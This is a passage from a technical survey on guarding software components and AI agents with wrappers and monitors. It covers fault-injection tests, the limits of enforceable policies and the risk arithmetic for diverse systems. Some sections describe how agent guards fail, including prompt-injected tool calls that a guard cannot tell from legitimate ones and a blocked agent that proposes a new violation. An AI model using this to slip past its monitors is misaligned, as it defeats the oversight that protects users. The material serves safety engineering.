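Each wrapper checked one rule about the kernel's behaviour over time. For example, if a running task creates another task with higher priority, the kernel must soon switch to the new task and put the old one back in the queue. The researchers wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen next or eventually. A compiler then turned each rule into a wrapper. Eighteen rules covered scheduling, eleven synchronisation between tasks, and two timers.

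These wrappers had far more information than the wrapper in the boiler experiment. They had a formal specification of the kernel, and they could read its internal data through a component the researchers had added to the kernel. A buyer of a closed product normally has neither such a specification nor access to internal data.

Rodríguez and colleagues injected three groups of faults and counted only those that the system encountered. The first group was bit flips in the parameters of synchronisation calls, and the second was bit flips in the code that runs the timers. The third was six specific timer errors, such as failing to put a timer in the queue. In the table, a failure is a missed deadline, a wrong result, or a hang of the application or the whole system.

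| Injected fault | Failures without wrappers | Failures with wrappers | Runs in which a wrapper detected the error first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips in call parameters | 0.9% of 1,451 runs | 1.3% of 1,450 runs | 19.8% |
| Bit flips in timer code | 5.0% of 1,347 runs | 4.6% of 1,364 runs | 3.7% |
| Six specific timer errors | 28.8% of 1,229 runs | None in 1,239 runs | 100% |

The last column on its own is misleading for the first group. The wrappers detected errors in almost a fifth of the runs, but failures did not become rarer because the kernel had already been catching these errors and returning an error code. The wrappers only found them sooner, which might help a later recovery mechanism. The slight rise in failures amounts to about six runs and could easily be due to chance.

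For the second group, the formula gives estimated coverage of about 8%, which could also be due to chance. With or without wrappers, half of all runs ended in an exception, because a flipped bit in program code often produces an instruction that the processor cannot execute. The remaining failures were mostly wrong results (3.1% of runs) and application hangs (1.5%).

The third group was different because the kernel's own checks could not detect these errors. Failing to start a task, for example, does not involve an illegal instruction. Without wrappers, the mine program produced wrong results in more than a quarter of the runs. The wrappers detected every injected error, including those in the other 71% of runs, which would have done no visible harm. These were not strictly false alarms, since the kernel had malfunctioned, but if each detection had stopped the pump, most of the stops would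 have been unnecessary.

Even the perfect score measures only D. The wrappers raised an error signal, and Rodríguez and colleagues left recovery for future work. They also controlled the computer's clock during the tests so that the wrappers' running time did not count. In separate measurements on a 75 MHz Pentium, the checks lengthened the methane-monitoring task, which had a deadline of 30 milliseconds, by as much as 18.1 milliseconds. A modern processor would need far less time, but the integrator would still have to show that the task meets its deadline with the wrappers running. One suggested remedy is to run a check only when there is time to spare, which would protect the deadline but reduce coverage when the system is busiest.

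### Why a measured figure does not transfer

The Toulouse results show that coverage belongs to a wrapper and a set of faults together. If pᵢ is the share of dangerous errors that belong to type i, and cᵢ is the wrapper's coverage for that type, then

overall coverage = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

Suppose a wrapper catches all errors of one type and 10% of another. If the first type accounts for 90% of dangerous errors in operation, overall coverage is 91%. If it accounts for 10%, coverage is 19%. In a laboratory test, the experimenter chooses the mix, so the measured coverage may differ from coverage in the field.

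More runs do not solve this problem. If a test finds no misses in n independent trials, the true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. About 29% of the 1,239 runs in the third group, or roughly 357, would have ended in failure without wrappers, so the miss rate for dangerous errors would be below about 0.8%. But this bound applies only to errors drawn from the same six types in the same proportions. Two of the six types caused 97% of the failures, and more runs with the same six would not show how often wrappers miss errors of other types.

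In *On the Selection of Error Model(s) For OS Robustness Evaluation*, Johansson, Suri and Murphy found that the method of injecting faults affected both the precision of their evaluation and the effort it took. They compared three ways of corrupting the calls between an operating system and its device drivers: flipping bits, choosing awkward values for each data type, and sending random values. Chen and May say that choosing representative faults was the main burden of their own experiments.

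A coverage figure also depends on the workload. The two timer errors that caused nearly all the failures in the mine program kept a periodic task from starting, and the program needed that task to compute its results. Another program on the same kernel might be unaffected by these errors, or might depend on functions that the mine program never called. A test cannot reveal a fault in code that the workload never runs. For this reason, *Inoculating Software For Survivability*, which describes injecting faults into five network services, also reports what share of each program's functions the tests executed.

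### Why silent wrong answers are harder to catch

A wrapper can easily detect a crash without having the correct answer, because the component stops replying or raises an exception. When the component returns a wrong answer on time and in the correct format, the wrapper needs an independent way to check it. Chen and May attribute many such failures to flawed algorithms, where the program runs as its author intended but the method is wrong. Designers tend to anticipate failures that halt the program, which are a small subset of all possible failures.

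In the Ballista tests, a wrapper that responded to every abnormal termination would have handled the 18% to 33% of tests that ended that way, but none of the 6% to 19% that gave no sign of error. To catch those, it would have had to detect that the input was invalid or that the function had not performed its task.

A wrapper can sometimes check one measurement against others of the same quantity. Chen and May tested this with software for a nuclear plant's protection system, in which three sensors measure each quantity. If the three readings agree closely enough, their wrapper passes on the average. If one is too far from the others, it uses only the remaining two. If it cannot establish a valid value, it reports that.

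Chen and May simulated 512 failures of the component and counted how many the wrapper missed. They tested two versions of the wrapper that did the same job, one of them with a new code structure, first singly and then in pairs. Because wrappers have bugs too, they also injected faults into the wrappers, with a different fault in each member of a pair. No arrangement missed more than about a tenth of the failures. Pairs missed fewer than single wrappers, and the pair with the new structure missed the fewest. Chen and May think this pair's faults were spread more evenly over the possible inputs, so the same input was less likely to defeat both wrappers.

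This is a better result than two of the three in Toulouse, but it depends on having three sensors. If the component is the only source of a value, the designer can try repeating the same check in a different form. Suppose a sensor unit triggers an alarm when pressure exceeds 100. For a reading of 98, the wrapper can add 7 to both numbers and have the unit compare 105 with 107. The result should be the same, so a different one would reveal an error. Chen and May propose this method for sensors whose output always rises with their input. It can reveal a fault that affects only certain values, but it will miss a fault that distorts both comparisons in the same way, because the two wrong results will match.

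Few components have such a convenient relation. A wrapper can easily check whether a report arrived and has the right number of pages, but it needs another source to check whether the sales figures are correct.

### Wrappers built from known failures

Engineers can use fault injection to build a wrapper as well as to test one. For example, they can run Ballista, collect the calls that crash the component, and write a wrapper that blocks those calls. If they then rerun the same tests, the wrapper should score close to 100%. That score confirms that the code works as intended, but it provides very little evidence about coverage in operation, because the engineers wrote the wrapper to pass those tests.

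Suppose the tests reveal eight dangerous faults and the wrapper blocks all eight. If these faults cause 80% of the dangerous errors in use, the wrapper's coverage is 80%. If they cause 5%, its coverage is 5%, unless the wrapper also catches some of the others. The second test gives the same perfect score in both cases. It would be fairer to build the wrapper from half of the failing calls and test it on the other half. This would show whether its rules work on new examples, though only of the kind the test program can generate.

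Whether a wrapper catches failures beyond the examples it was based on depends on how its rules are written. A wrapper that rejects one particular illegal pointer protects against almost nothing else, while one that checks every pointer before passing it on may also protect untested functions. Neither would catch a function that rounds a valid number incorrectly.

Popov and colleagues accept that integrators should use known bug reports when they design wrappers, but warn that this cannot solve every problem in a complex system. Van der Meulen and colleagues likewise criticise most earlier work on protective wrappers for assuming that designers can learn which messages will make a component fail.

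Even so, an integrator can justify blocking a particular failure without knowing a wrapper's overall coverage. If a short piece of code can intercept an exception that can stop a ship's engines, the ship is better off with that code, whatever other faults the software contains. Van der Meulen and colleagues give HEALERS as an example of this approach. False alarms are also less of a concern than usual with HEALERS, because a correct program has no reason to pass an illegal pointer to a library function.

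The argument is weaker for less obvious failures, where false alarms may outweigh the benefit. It also supports only a limited claim about safety. If a known exception would have stopped the engines about once a year, the integrator can claim to have removed roughly one stoppage a year, but the rate of stoppages from causes nobody has seen yet remains as uncertain as before.

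## Which failures can no external guard catch?

If a wrapper misses a failure because nobody anticipated it, an engineer can add a check after discovering it. Other failures would get past even a wrapper with no mistakes. Some rules are impossible to enforce by watching a program and stopping it. A wrong value may look exactly like a right one, and a guard may lack reliable information about its surroundings. Detecting a failure is also of little use if it is too late to prevent the harm.

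### Rules that stopping cannot enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a step that would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system access controls work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but it has no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done with different inputs.

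The monitor therefore has to evaluate each run on its own and decide within a finite number of steps whether it breaks the rule. It also has to stop a run that breaks the rule even if later steps might correct the violation, because the program might end before taking them. The rules that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which require that some particular bad thing never happens. More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it begins with a finite sequence of steps after which the run can no longer satisfy the rule.

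One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program when it next tries to send a message.

Now suppose the rule is that a customer who has paid must receive the service. After the payment, the monitor can block every action by the seller's program except providing the service, but it can't make the program provide it. If the program does nothing, the monitor has nothing to block, and at any point the service might still arrive later.

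A deadline turns this into a safety property, since a late seller breaks the rule at a definite moment. The monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the program does not stop the clock. Schneider makes this point about a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a shared resource. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it reaches the limit, but the person waiting still doesn't get the resource.

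Secrecy is difficult for another reason. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret were different, which a single run cannot show. Designers can use a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file, but it will also block harmless messages.

Schneider notes that the requirements for safety-critical systems are mostly safety properties. "No 'burner on' command above the temperature limit" is one, so this result limits the boiler's designer very little. It matters more when inaction is harmful. A guard that can only block actions can keep an agent from sending a patient's test results to the wrong doctor, but it cannot ensure that the right doctor ever gets them.

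### What a guard gains by editing actions

Many wrappers can do more than stop a component. The one in the boiler experiment, for example, replaced bad commands. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, analysed monitors that can also suppress individual actions, insert new ones, or do both. They call a monitor that can do all of these things an edit automaton.

A monitor is expected to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. Without transparency, a monitor could enforce any rule that permits doing nothing by blocking every action, like a guard that keeps a burner off all day.

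Their main example is a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them, before or after. When a customer takes ten apples before paying, a monitor that can only stop the transaction must either let the customer continue and risk never receiving payment, or step in and risk interrupting an honest purchase. An edit automaton can hold back the taking of the apples until the customer pays, then release both actions together.

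For runs that eventually end, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a computer can check on a single run. It holds back the program's actions until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. For these programs, edit automata can still enforce every reasonable safety property and some rules that require something good to happen eventually.

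However, holding an action back works only if the program can continue without its result, and interactive programs often can't. An agent that searches for flights has to see the prices before it can choose a flight. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if a monitor must pass on each valid action before the program attempts the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, then the ability to edit actions doesn't let the monitor enforce anything beyond safety properties.

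*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this to AI agents whose guards decide on each action before it takes irreversible effect. Its example is a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation appeared. A guard that must decide immediately cannot enforce the rule, because the confirmation may never come once the money has gone, and blocking the payment would also disrupt runs in which the confirmation would have come. Letting the guard substitute a different action does not help. The integrator may be able to avoid the problem by redesigning the tool so that one call both makes the payment and sends the confirmation.

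Agents also write and run programs, so a guard may have to judge a program before it runs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program that has a given dangerous behaviour and let every other program through. A guard can still block all the dangerous programs if it also blocks some harmless ones. Limiting how long the programs run also helps. According to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a checker can always judge a program's first T steps correctly, but this generally takes about as much work as running them. The paper does not claim that deployed agents fail or give a probability of harm.

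### Wrong values that look reasonable

These theorems assume that the guard can recognise a forbidden step when it occurs, but often it can't. For example, if 140 degrees is a normal temperature for the boiler, a range check will pass a reading of 140 even when the water is at 180.

If a right and a wrong message are identical, no check on the message alone can distinguish them. Ray demonstrated this with 123 pairs of tool calls from tasks in AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents. The two calls in each pair were identical to the last byte, and so were the instructions behind them, but one instruction came from the user and the other from the output of a tool, where an attacker might have planted it. A guard that receives only the call can do no better than chance at telling the two apart.

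Ray then gave three language models the source of the instruction as well, and had them score how suspicious each call was. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, gave the unauthorised call the higher score in about 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 56%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%. The guard therefore needed both more information and a model capable of using it. Ray also proves that, for a single decision, any given set of information has a best achievable trade-off between missed violations and false alarms, which no combination of guards with the same information can improve on.

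Many useful rules don't require such judgement. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined 126 safety and security requirements for an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Fixed rules in ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. For example, the booking system can refuse to cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken. The rest were mostly of four kinds:

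- communicating in a certain style or tone;
- not making up information;
- following a set procedure;
- using common sense to interpret a rule.

Procedures are on this list because a guard may be unable to detect their steps. A rule like "never do B before A" is a safety property, so it has an enforceable form, but the steps may take place in conversation. The airline's agent is supposed to ask for the customer's details first and the details of the trip second, and a simple program cannot reliably tell when the customer has finished answering the first question.

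Rewording a rule can make it easier for a guard to enforce, but the new rule may block valid requests. The airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a guard could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation". A guard can check this easily, but it would deny compensation to a customer who writes "I want my money back".

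The 74% figure applies to agents with narrow tasks and clearly stated rules. Few benchmarks state rules precise enough to verify, so Hong and colleagues had to use AI models to write the rules for the medical assistant. Only seven of the 80 benchmarks they reviewed had rules that precise, and only one of those seven was for general-purpose agents.

### Guards that depend on AI to perceive the world

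A guard may also need to know what is happening around the system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two kinds of model it can use. A *local model* represents the current surroundings, such as the positions of nearby cars, while a *domain model* represents how things behave, such as how quickly a car can brake. People can write a domain model and verify it by conventional methods. The local model is harder, because in many settings only AI can build a sufficiently detailed one from sensor data.

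They therefore distinguish assured guards, which use no AI for either perception or action, from unassured guards, which depend on AI, usually for perception. An unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a given block of airspace can have an assured guard. Even if AI flies the aircraft, a conventional navigation system can determine its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the aircraft is about to cross the boundary, or "geofence", whatever the AI's reason for choosing that course.

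A self-driving car has no such simple boundary, because whether it is safe to move forward depends on pedestrians, other vehicles, road signs and the layout of the road. A conventional guard can detect an obstacle ahead by radar and apply the brakes, but forward collisions are only one hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories.

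Four of the numbered ways to combine AI with guards show how much depends on where the local model comes from. Here, a "backup guard" has its own conventional sensors, while an "action guard" checks the AI's planned actions against the AI's own local model.

| Architecture | Guards | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Backup guard only | Yes, if the backup covers the hazards and its interventions are acceptable |
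| 3 | Action guard only | No, because errors in the local model also mislead the guard |
| 4 | Both | Yes, because of the backup, which should have to intervene less often than in architecture 2 |
| 7 | Both, with several different AI perception systems contributing to the local model | Yes, because of the backup, with better grounds for expecting few interventions |

Architecture 3 shows why verifying a guard's code is not enough. Engineers might prove that the action guard never approves a path through an object in the local model. But if a pedestrian is missing from that model, the guard will approve a path through the pedestrian, as its specification requires.

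A local model can fail even when the sensors detect something. In Arizona on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. The car had cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light), and it used a priority scheme to combine their results. Bloomfield and Rushby list how the car classified her before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
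|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar |

Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, so it never established where she was heading. An action guard that relied on the same tracking would have had no trajectory to compare with the car's path. A simpler guard that reacted to anything in the road, whatever its type, might have done better. Bloomfield and Rushby describe Uber's way of combining its sensors as particularly poor and say that developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to assure those either.

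Software agents pose a similar problem when a guard cannot tell what a tool will do. *Agentao* (2026) describes a software layer that controls which tools an agent may use. The layer can reject unknown tools and require confirmation for risky ones, but it cannot fully predict the consequences of every external tool, and third-party extensions may have effects outside its control. Schneider's ban on sending messages has the same weakness, since it works only if the designer has identified every way the program can send one.

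Sometimes the integrator can change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a self-driving shuttle bus on its own isolated track instead of on a public road. For an agent that pays invoices, the equivalent might be a separate bank account holding only as much money as the company can afford to lose. The bank can enforce that limit without assessing the invoices.

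### The case for guards that use AI

Assured guards tend to be crude. Automatic emergency braking can react to a false alarm, or brake hard when slowing slightly a few seconds earlier would have been enough. Sudden braking can also cause a rear-end collision. A guard with better perception could recognise more hazards, and do so sooner.

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a car approaching an object that its main AI takes for a cardboard box and is prepared to drive over. When the car gets close, the emergency system detects an unidentified obstacle and slams on the brakes. A separate AI safety system could have noticed the obstacle earlier and moved the car into another lane as a precaution. Nobody can assure that this system will always work, but when it does, the car doesn't need the emergency brake.

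Nuclear power stations use a similar arrangement, but with conventional software. A control system runs the plant, and a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds while it continues to operate. If the limitation system fails, an assured shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system only has to reduce the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

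This is a good argument for adding AI guards to an assured backup, where their failures mostly cause inconvenience, but not for replacing the backup with them. An AI guard may also share the main system's blind spots. If both use the same local model and a pedestrian is missing from it, only the emergency brake is left to protect that person. Giving the AI guard its own sensors or perception software should help, but engineers cannot assume that the two systems will fail independently, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. Differences between the two systems' pictures of the road can also cause false alarms.

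### When nothing can prevent the harm in time

Besides detecting the danger, a guard needs a safe state, or an action that it can undo, and enough time to use it:

time to detect + time to respond + time to reach the safe state < time until harm

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v and braking at a constant rate a, the last two terms set a minimum. The car travels v²/2a before it stops, so the brakes must come on at least v/2a seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle. At 18 metres per second (about 40 miles per hour) and with braking of 7 metres per second squared, that is about 1.3 seconds. A warning 1.2 seconds before impact, when the Uber car made its last classification, would be slightly too late to avoid a collision at that speed even if the brakes responded instantly, though it could still make the collision much less severe.

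Some systems need continued control to stay safe after they stop. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down after the earthquake, but their fuel still gave off heat and the plant lost the power needed to cool it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a complete nuclear shutdown can require both automatic systems and expert operators. Van der Meulen and colleagues warn that temporary remedies, such as substituting sensor values, may be acceptable only for a short while. After that, a boiler's wrapper can turn off the burner, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent, because switching off its engines would create a new emergency.

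Refusing an AI agent's action is often safe if the guard acts before the action takes effect. Detecting confidential data in an email after it has been sent doesn't undo the disclosure. The agent also keeps running after a refusal and may try something else. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a guard. When blocked, one stops safely, while the other proposes a new violation. An engineer who had only observed them without a guard could not tell which was which.

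The same thing happened in an experiment where Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks, with and without a guard, while attackers used instructions to try to misdirect it. With one of the guards, 29 attacks succeeded only when the guard was absent, but 22 succeeded only when it was present. The guard's intervention had changed what the agent did next, so blocking a dangerous action did not reliably leave the system in a safe state.

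### Failures between components that work as specified

In the failures discussed so far, a component or the information it received was faulty. Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss *system failures*, which arise from unexpected interactions between components that all meet their requirements. Their examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket, though a faulty component can also help set off such a failure.

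Guards can contribute to these failures. A self-driving car's main system may correctly determine that a manoeuvre is safe, but the manoeuvre may bring the car close enough to an obstacle to trigger the emergency brake. The brake also works as specified, and the car behind hits the stopped car. To prevent this, the main system has to account for the emergency brake's behaviour when it plans a manoeuvre.

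Similarly, suppose a company has two agents, each behind a wrapper that limits payments to £1,000 per supplier per day. A supplier sends the same £800 invoice to both agents. Each agent pays a genuine invoice, each wrapper correctly approves the payment, and the company pays twice. Schneider shows that several monitors on the same program together enforce all their rules, but these two wrappers monitor different agents. A check on the company's bank account could catch the second payment.

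Bloomfield and Rushby think system failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. A guard against collisions would not have intervened, since a car can obstruct a fire engine without touching anything.

Engineers can look for such interactions in advance with some methods of hazard analysis, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which considers the people and organisations around a machine as well as the machine. Researchers who applied it to an AI system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice found previously unrecognised hazards. Engineers may then be able to write a rule against such a hazard, but they have to put the guard where it can observe all the components involved, which may be far from the component they set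 out to wrap.

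## How is the risk that remains behind a guard calculated?

For one component and one guard, the simplest estimate of residual risk needs two numbers: how often the component makes a dangerous error, and the guard's coverage. If p is the probability that an action is dangerously wrong and c is the coverage, the probability that an action causes harm is

p(1 − c)

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day, each with a probability p = 0.01 of being a dangerous error, and the guard stops a fraction c = 0.99 of those errors. The agent makes about ten dangerous errors a day. The guard stops 9.9 of them on average, so one gets through roughly every ten days, or about 36 a year.

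A small mistake in c can make the calculated risk very inaccurate. If the true coverage is 0.98 instead of 0.99, twice as many errors get through. Halving the component's error rate reduces harm as much as halving the share of errors that the guard misses, so an engineer can work on whichever is easier to improve.

The guard also blocks some correct actions. Let f be the probability that it blocks an action that was in order. The agent takes 990 correct actions a day, so if f = 0.01 there are 9.9 false alarms a day, as many as real ones. If a missed error costs H and a false alarm costs K, the average cost per action is

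p(1 − c)H + (1 − p)fK

With H at £10,000 and K at £5, missed errors cost £1,000 a day and false alarms about £50.

### Why multiplying two failure rates misleads

In this formula, c is the guard's coverage of the errors that this particular component makes in use. Engineers seldom have enough of those errors to measure c. Testing the component and the guard separately and multiplying their failure rates gives the correct remaining risk only if the guard's chance of missing an error is unrelated to the component's chance of making one.

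Suppose an agent processes invoices, nine in ten of which are easy. The rest are hard, perhaps because they are badly scanned or in an unfamiliar format. Assume that within each class, the agent and the guard fail independently.

| | Easy invoices | Hard invoices | All invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Probability that the component makes a dangerous error | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0109 |
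| Probability that the guard would miss it | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0309 |
| Probability that both fail | 0.000001 | 0.03 | 0.0030 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0109 × 0.0309, or about 0.00034. The true rate is about 0.0030, nearly nine times higher. At 1,000 invoices a day, this is about three harmful errors a day instead of about one every three days.

The averages are misleading because 92% of the component's errors occur on hard invoices, where the guard is weak. If every invoice contained an error, the guard would miss only 3% of the errors, but it misses 28% of those the component actually makes. Its coverage is therefore 72%, not 97%.

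The general formula has an extra term for this effect. Let p(x) be the component's probability of failure on a demand x, meaning an occasion when the system has to respond, and let m(x) be the probability that the guard misses that failure. Then

probability that both fail = (average of p) × (average of m) + Cov(p(x), m(x))

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the demands that are hard for the component tend to be hard for the guard too. In the invoice example it is about 0.0027, eight times the product of the averages.

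This formula comes from research on software diversity, the practice of running separately written programs for the same task in the hope that they will not fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review the theory. Its starting point is a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. They defined the difficulty of a demand, θ(x), as the probability that a randomly chosen program for the task would fail on it. Even if two teams never communicate, and their programs fail independently on any given demand, the probability that both fail on a random demand is

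(average of θ)² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var, is zero only if every demand is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure suggests that the demand was hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with five possible demands and four possible programs. A single program fails with probability 0.0058. Squaring that gives 0.0000336 as the probability that both programs in a pair fail, but the true probability is 0.0037, about 110 times higher.

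Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose, for example, that another guard for the invoice agent misses 3.4% of errors on easy invoices and 0.1% on hard ones. Its average is the same as before, about 3.1%, but the probability that both fail drops to 0.00004, because this guard catches nearly all errors on the hard invoices, where the component is weak. This is a good reason to build a guard on a different principle from the component. However, Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system.

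Experiments support the theory. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Systems that took a majority vote among three versions were still, on average, ten times more reliable than single versions. But some of these trios were less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to any one system. In another experiment, with a design closer to a wrapper, a second program took over when a check rejected the main program's output. This masked about 70% of the main program's failures, which is useful but far below 99%.

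### A guard that may be perfect

An engineer can avoid the covariance by estimating how likely the guard is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail, instead of how often it fails. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) takes this approach to a system that pairs a complex component with a very simple guard, either of which can put the system into a safe state.

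They call a channel "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, however long it is in use. The standard is the safety requirement, not the full specification, so a guard that misspells a word in its log can still be perfect. Since nobody can be certain of perfection, the guard is only "possibly perfect". If p is the component's probability of failure on demand and b is the probability that the guard is imperfect, then

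probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ p × b

The proof takes three steps:

1. The system fails only if the component and the guard both fail. A perfect guard never fails, so the system can fail only when the component fails and the guard is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect guard, namely that it fails every time the component does. The system's probability of failure is then at most the probability that the component fails and the guard is imperfect.
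3. The guard's imperfection is the same for every demand. Learning that the guard is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether the component will fail on this particular demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The last step fails for ordinary reliability figures. In the invoice example, the guard was more likely to miss an error in the class of invoices where the component was more likely to make one. Imperfection is constant across demands, so its covariance with the component's chance of error is zero.

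With p = 0.01 and b = 0.01, the bound is 0.0001 per action, or an average of one harmful error every ten days at 1,000 actions a day. A guard with 99% coverage gave the same average, but with that guard the company could expect harmful errors to keep getting through at about that rate. With this one, there is a 99% chance that no error ever gets through and a 1% chance that the guard has a fault which, in the worst case, lets through all ten errors every day. A thousand companies that install the same guard share any fault it has, so they cannot count on the average either. Littlewood and Rushby interpret b as the share of imperfect programs among all those that the same development process might have produced.

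The bound also depends on conditions that many guards don't meet. The guard must be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable, there must be very little machinery connecting it to the component, and the safety requirement must be the right one. A short program that enforces a payment limit might meet these conditions. If the guard is a language model that judges whether a payment looks suspicious, nobody could seriously claim that it will never make a mistake, so the engineer has to estimate the covariance instead.

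Littlewood and Rushby consider values of b between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for thoroughly verified software, but admit that assessors have no experience estimating the probability of imperfection. A single failure during the guard's final testing would also invalidate the claim, because it would prove the guard imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the guard entirely.

### Faults that the component and the guard share

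The proof treats p and b as known numbers. In practice an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs can depend on each other. For example, if the component fails a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the safety requirement. That would also be a reason to doubt a guard built from the same requirement.

Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability s for faults common to both, and assuming that the system always fails if there is such a fault. The bound becomes

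s + (1 − s) × p × b

For the boiler, s includes the chance that the controller and the guard rely on the same broken thermometer. With s = 0.00001, p = 0.001 and b = 0.01, the result is about 0.00002, half of it from shared faults.

The table shows what happens if the engineers then improve the component, the guard or both.

| s | p | b | Bound on the system's probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
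| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000101 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001001 |

Making the guard a hundred times better only halves the total risk, and improving the component after that barely lowers it. Once p × b is well below s, reducing the risk much further requires separating the two systems, for instance by giving the guard its own sensor. Littlewood and Rushby think a much smaller s, such as one in ten million, could be plausible for true common-cause failures. They choose a larger value to also cover the dependence between the assessor's beliefs.

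Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, needs no assumption about how those beliefs are related. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that p is below 0.0001, and 90% confident that b is below 0.0001. If both claims are true, the product of p and b is below 0.00000001. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5% plus 10%, or 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident in that bound. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". However, the method sets no limit on how unreliable the system might be if either claim is wrong.

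### Guards that act when they should not

Littlewood and Rushby include false alarms in their analysis of monitored systems, where a component does all the work and a monitor can only raise an alarm or trigger a recovery. Here p is the number of dangerous errors the component makes per hour. The expected cost per hour is at most

H(s₁ + p × b₁) + K(s₂ + g × b₂)

A missed error causes a loss of H, and an unnecessary intervention causes a loss of K. The monitor has probability b₁ of containing a fault that could make it miss an error, and probability b₂ of containing one that could make it intervene unnecessarily. If it contains the second kind of fault, it intervenes unnecessarily g times per hour. Shared equipment, such as a sensor, causes missed errors at rate s₁ and unnecessary interventions at rate s₂.

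The component's error rate reduces the expected harm from missed errors, since the monitor's faults do no harm until the component goes wrong. A modest claim for b₁, such as 0.001, therefore brings a large benefit. The error rate doesn't reduce the expected harm from unnecessary interventions, which can happen at any time. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that b₂ may need to be about one in a million, unless interventions do little harm or testing shows that g is small. With g around 0.001, a b₂ of about 0.001 could be enough.

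Their two examples come from aircraft. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and responded by resetting the equipment that carried the data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset temporarily blanked the main instrument displays the pilots needed for the recovery.

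Trying to prevent false alarms can also make a guard useless. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer was issuing correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

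The A300's monitor did exactly what its designers had specified, so proving its software perfect would not have helped. A guard can apply its rule perfectly even if the rule is poor at identifying danger. For example, a guard can be perfect at blocking payments above £1,000, but not, in the same sense, at blocking fraud. How well a rule identifies danger varies from one situation to another, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a question of reliability, to which the simple product does not apply.

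A better rule can help more than better software. For the A340, Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how fuel was distributed among the tanks, which the aircraft's safety case would cover anyway. This check would have raised the alarm earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to raise it without cause. For the A300, they doubt that a good enough rule existed and think the designers should have changed the system instead.

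### How much testing a claim needs

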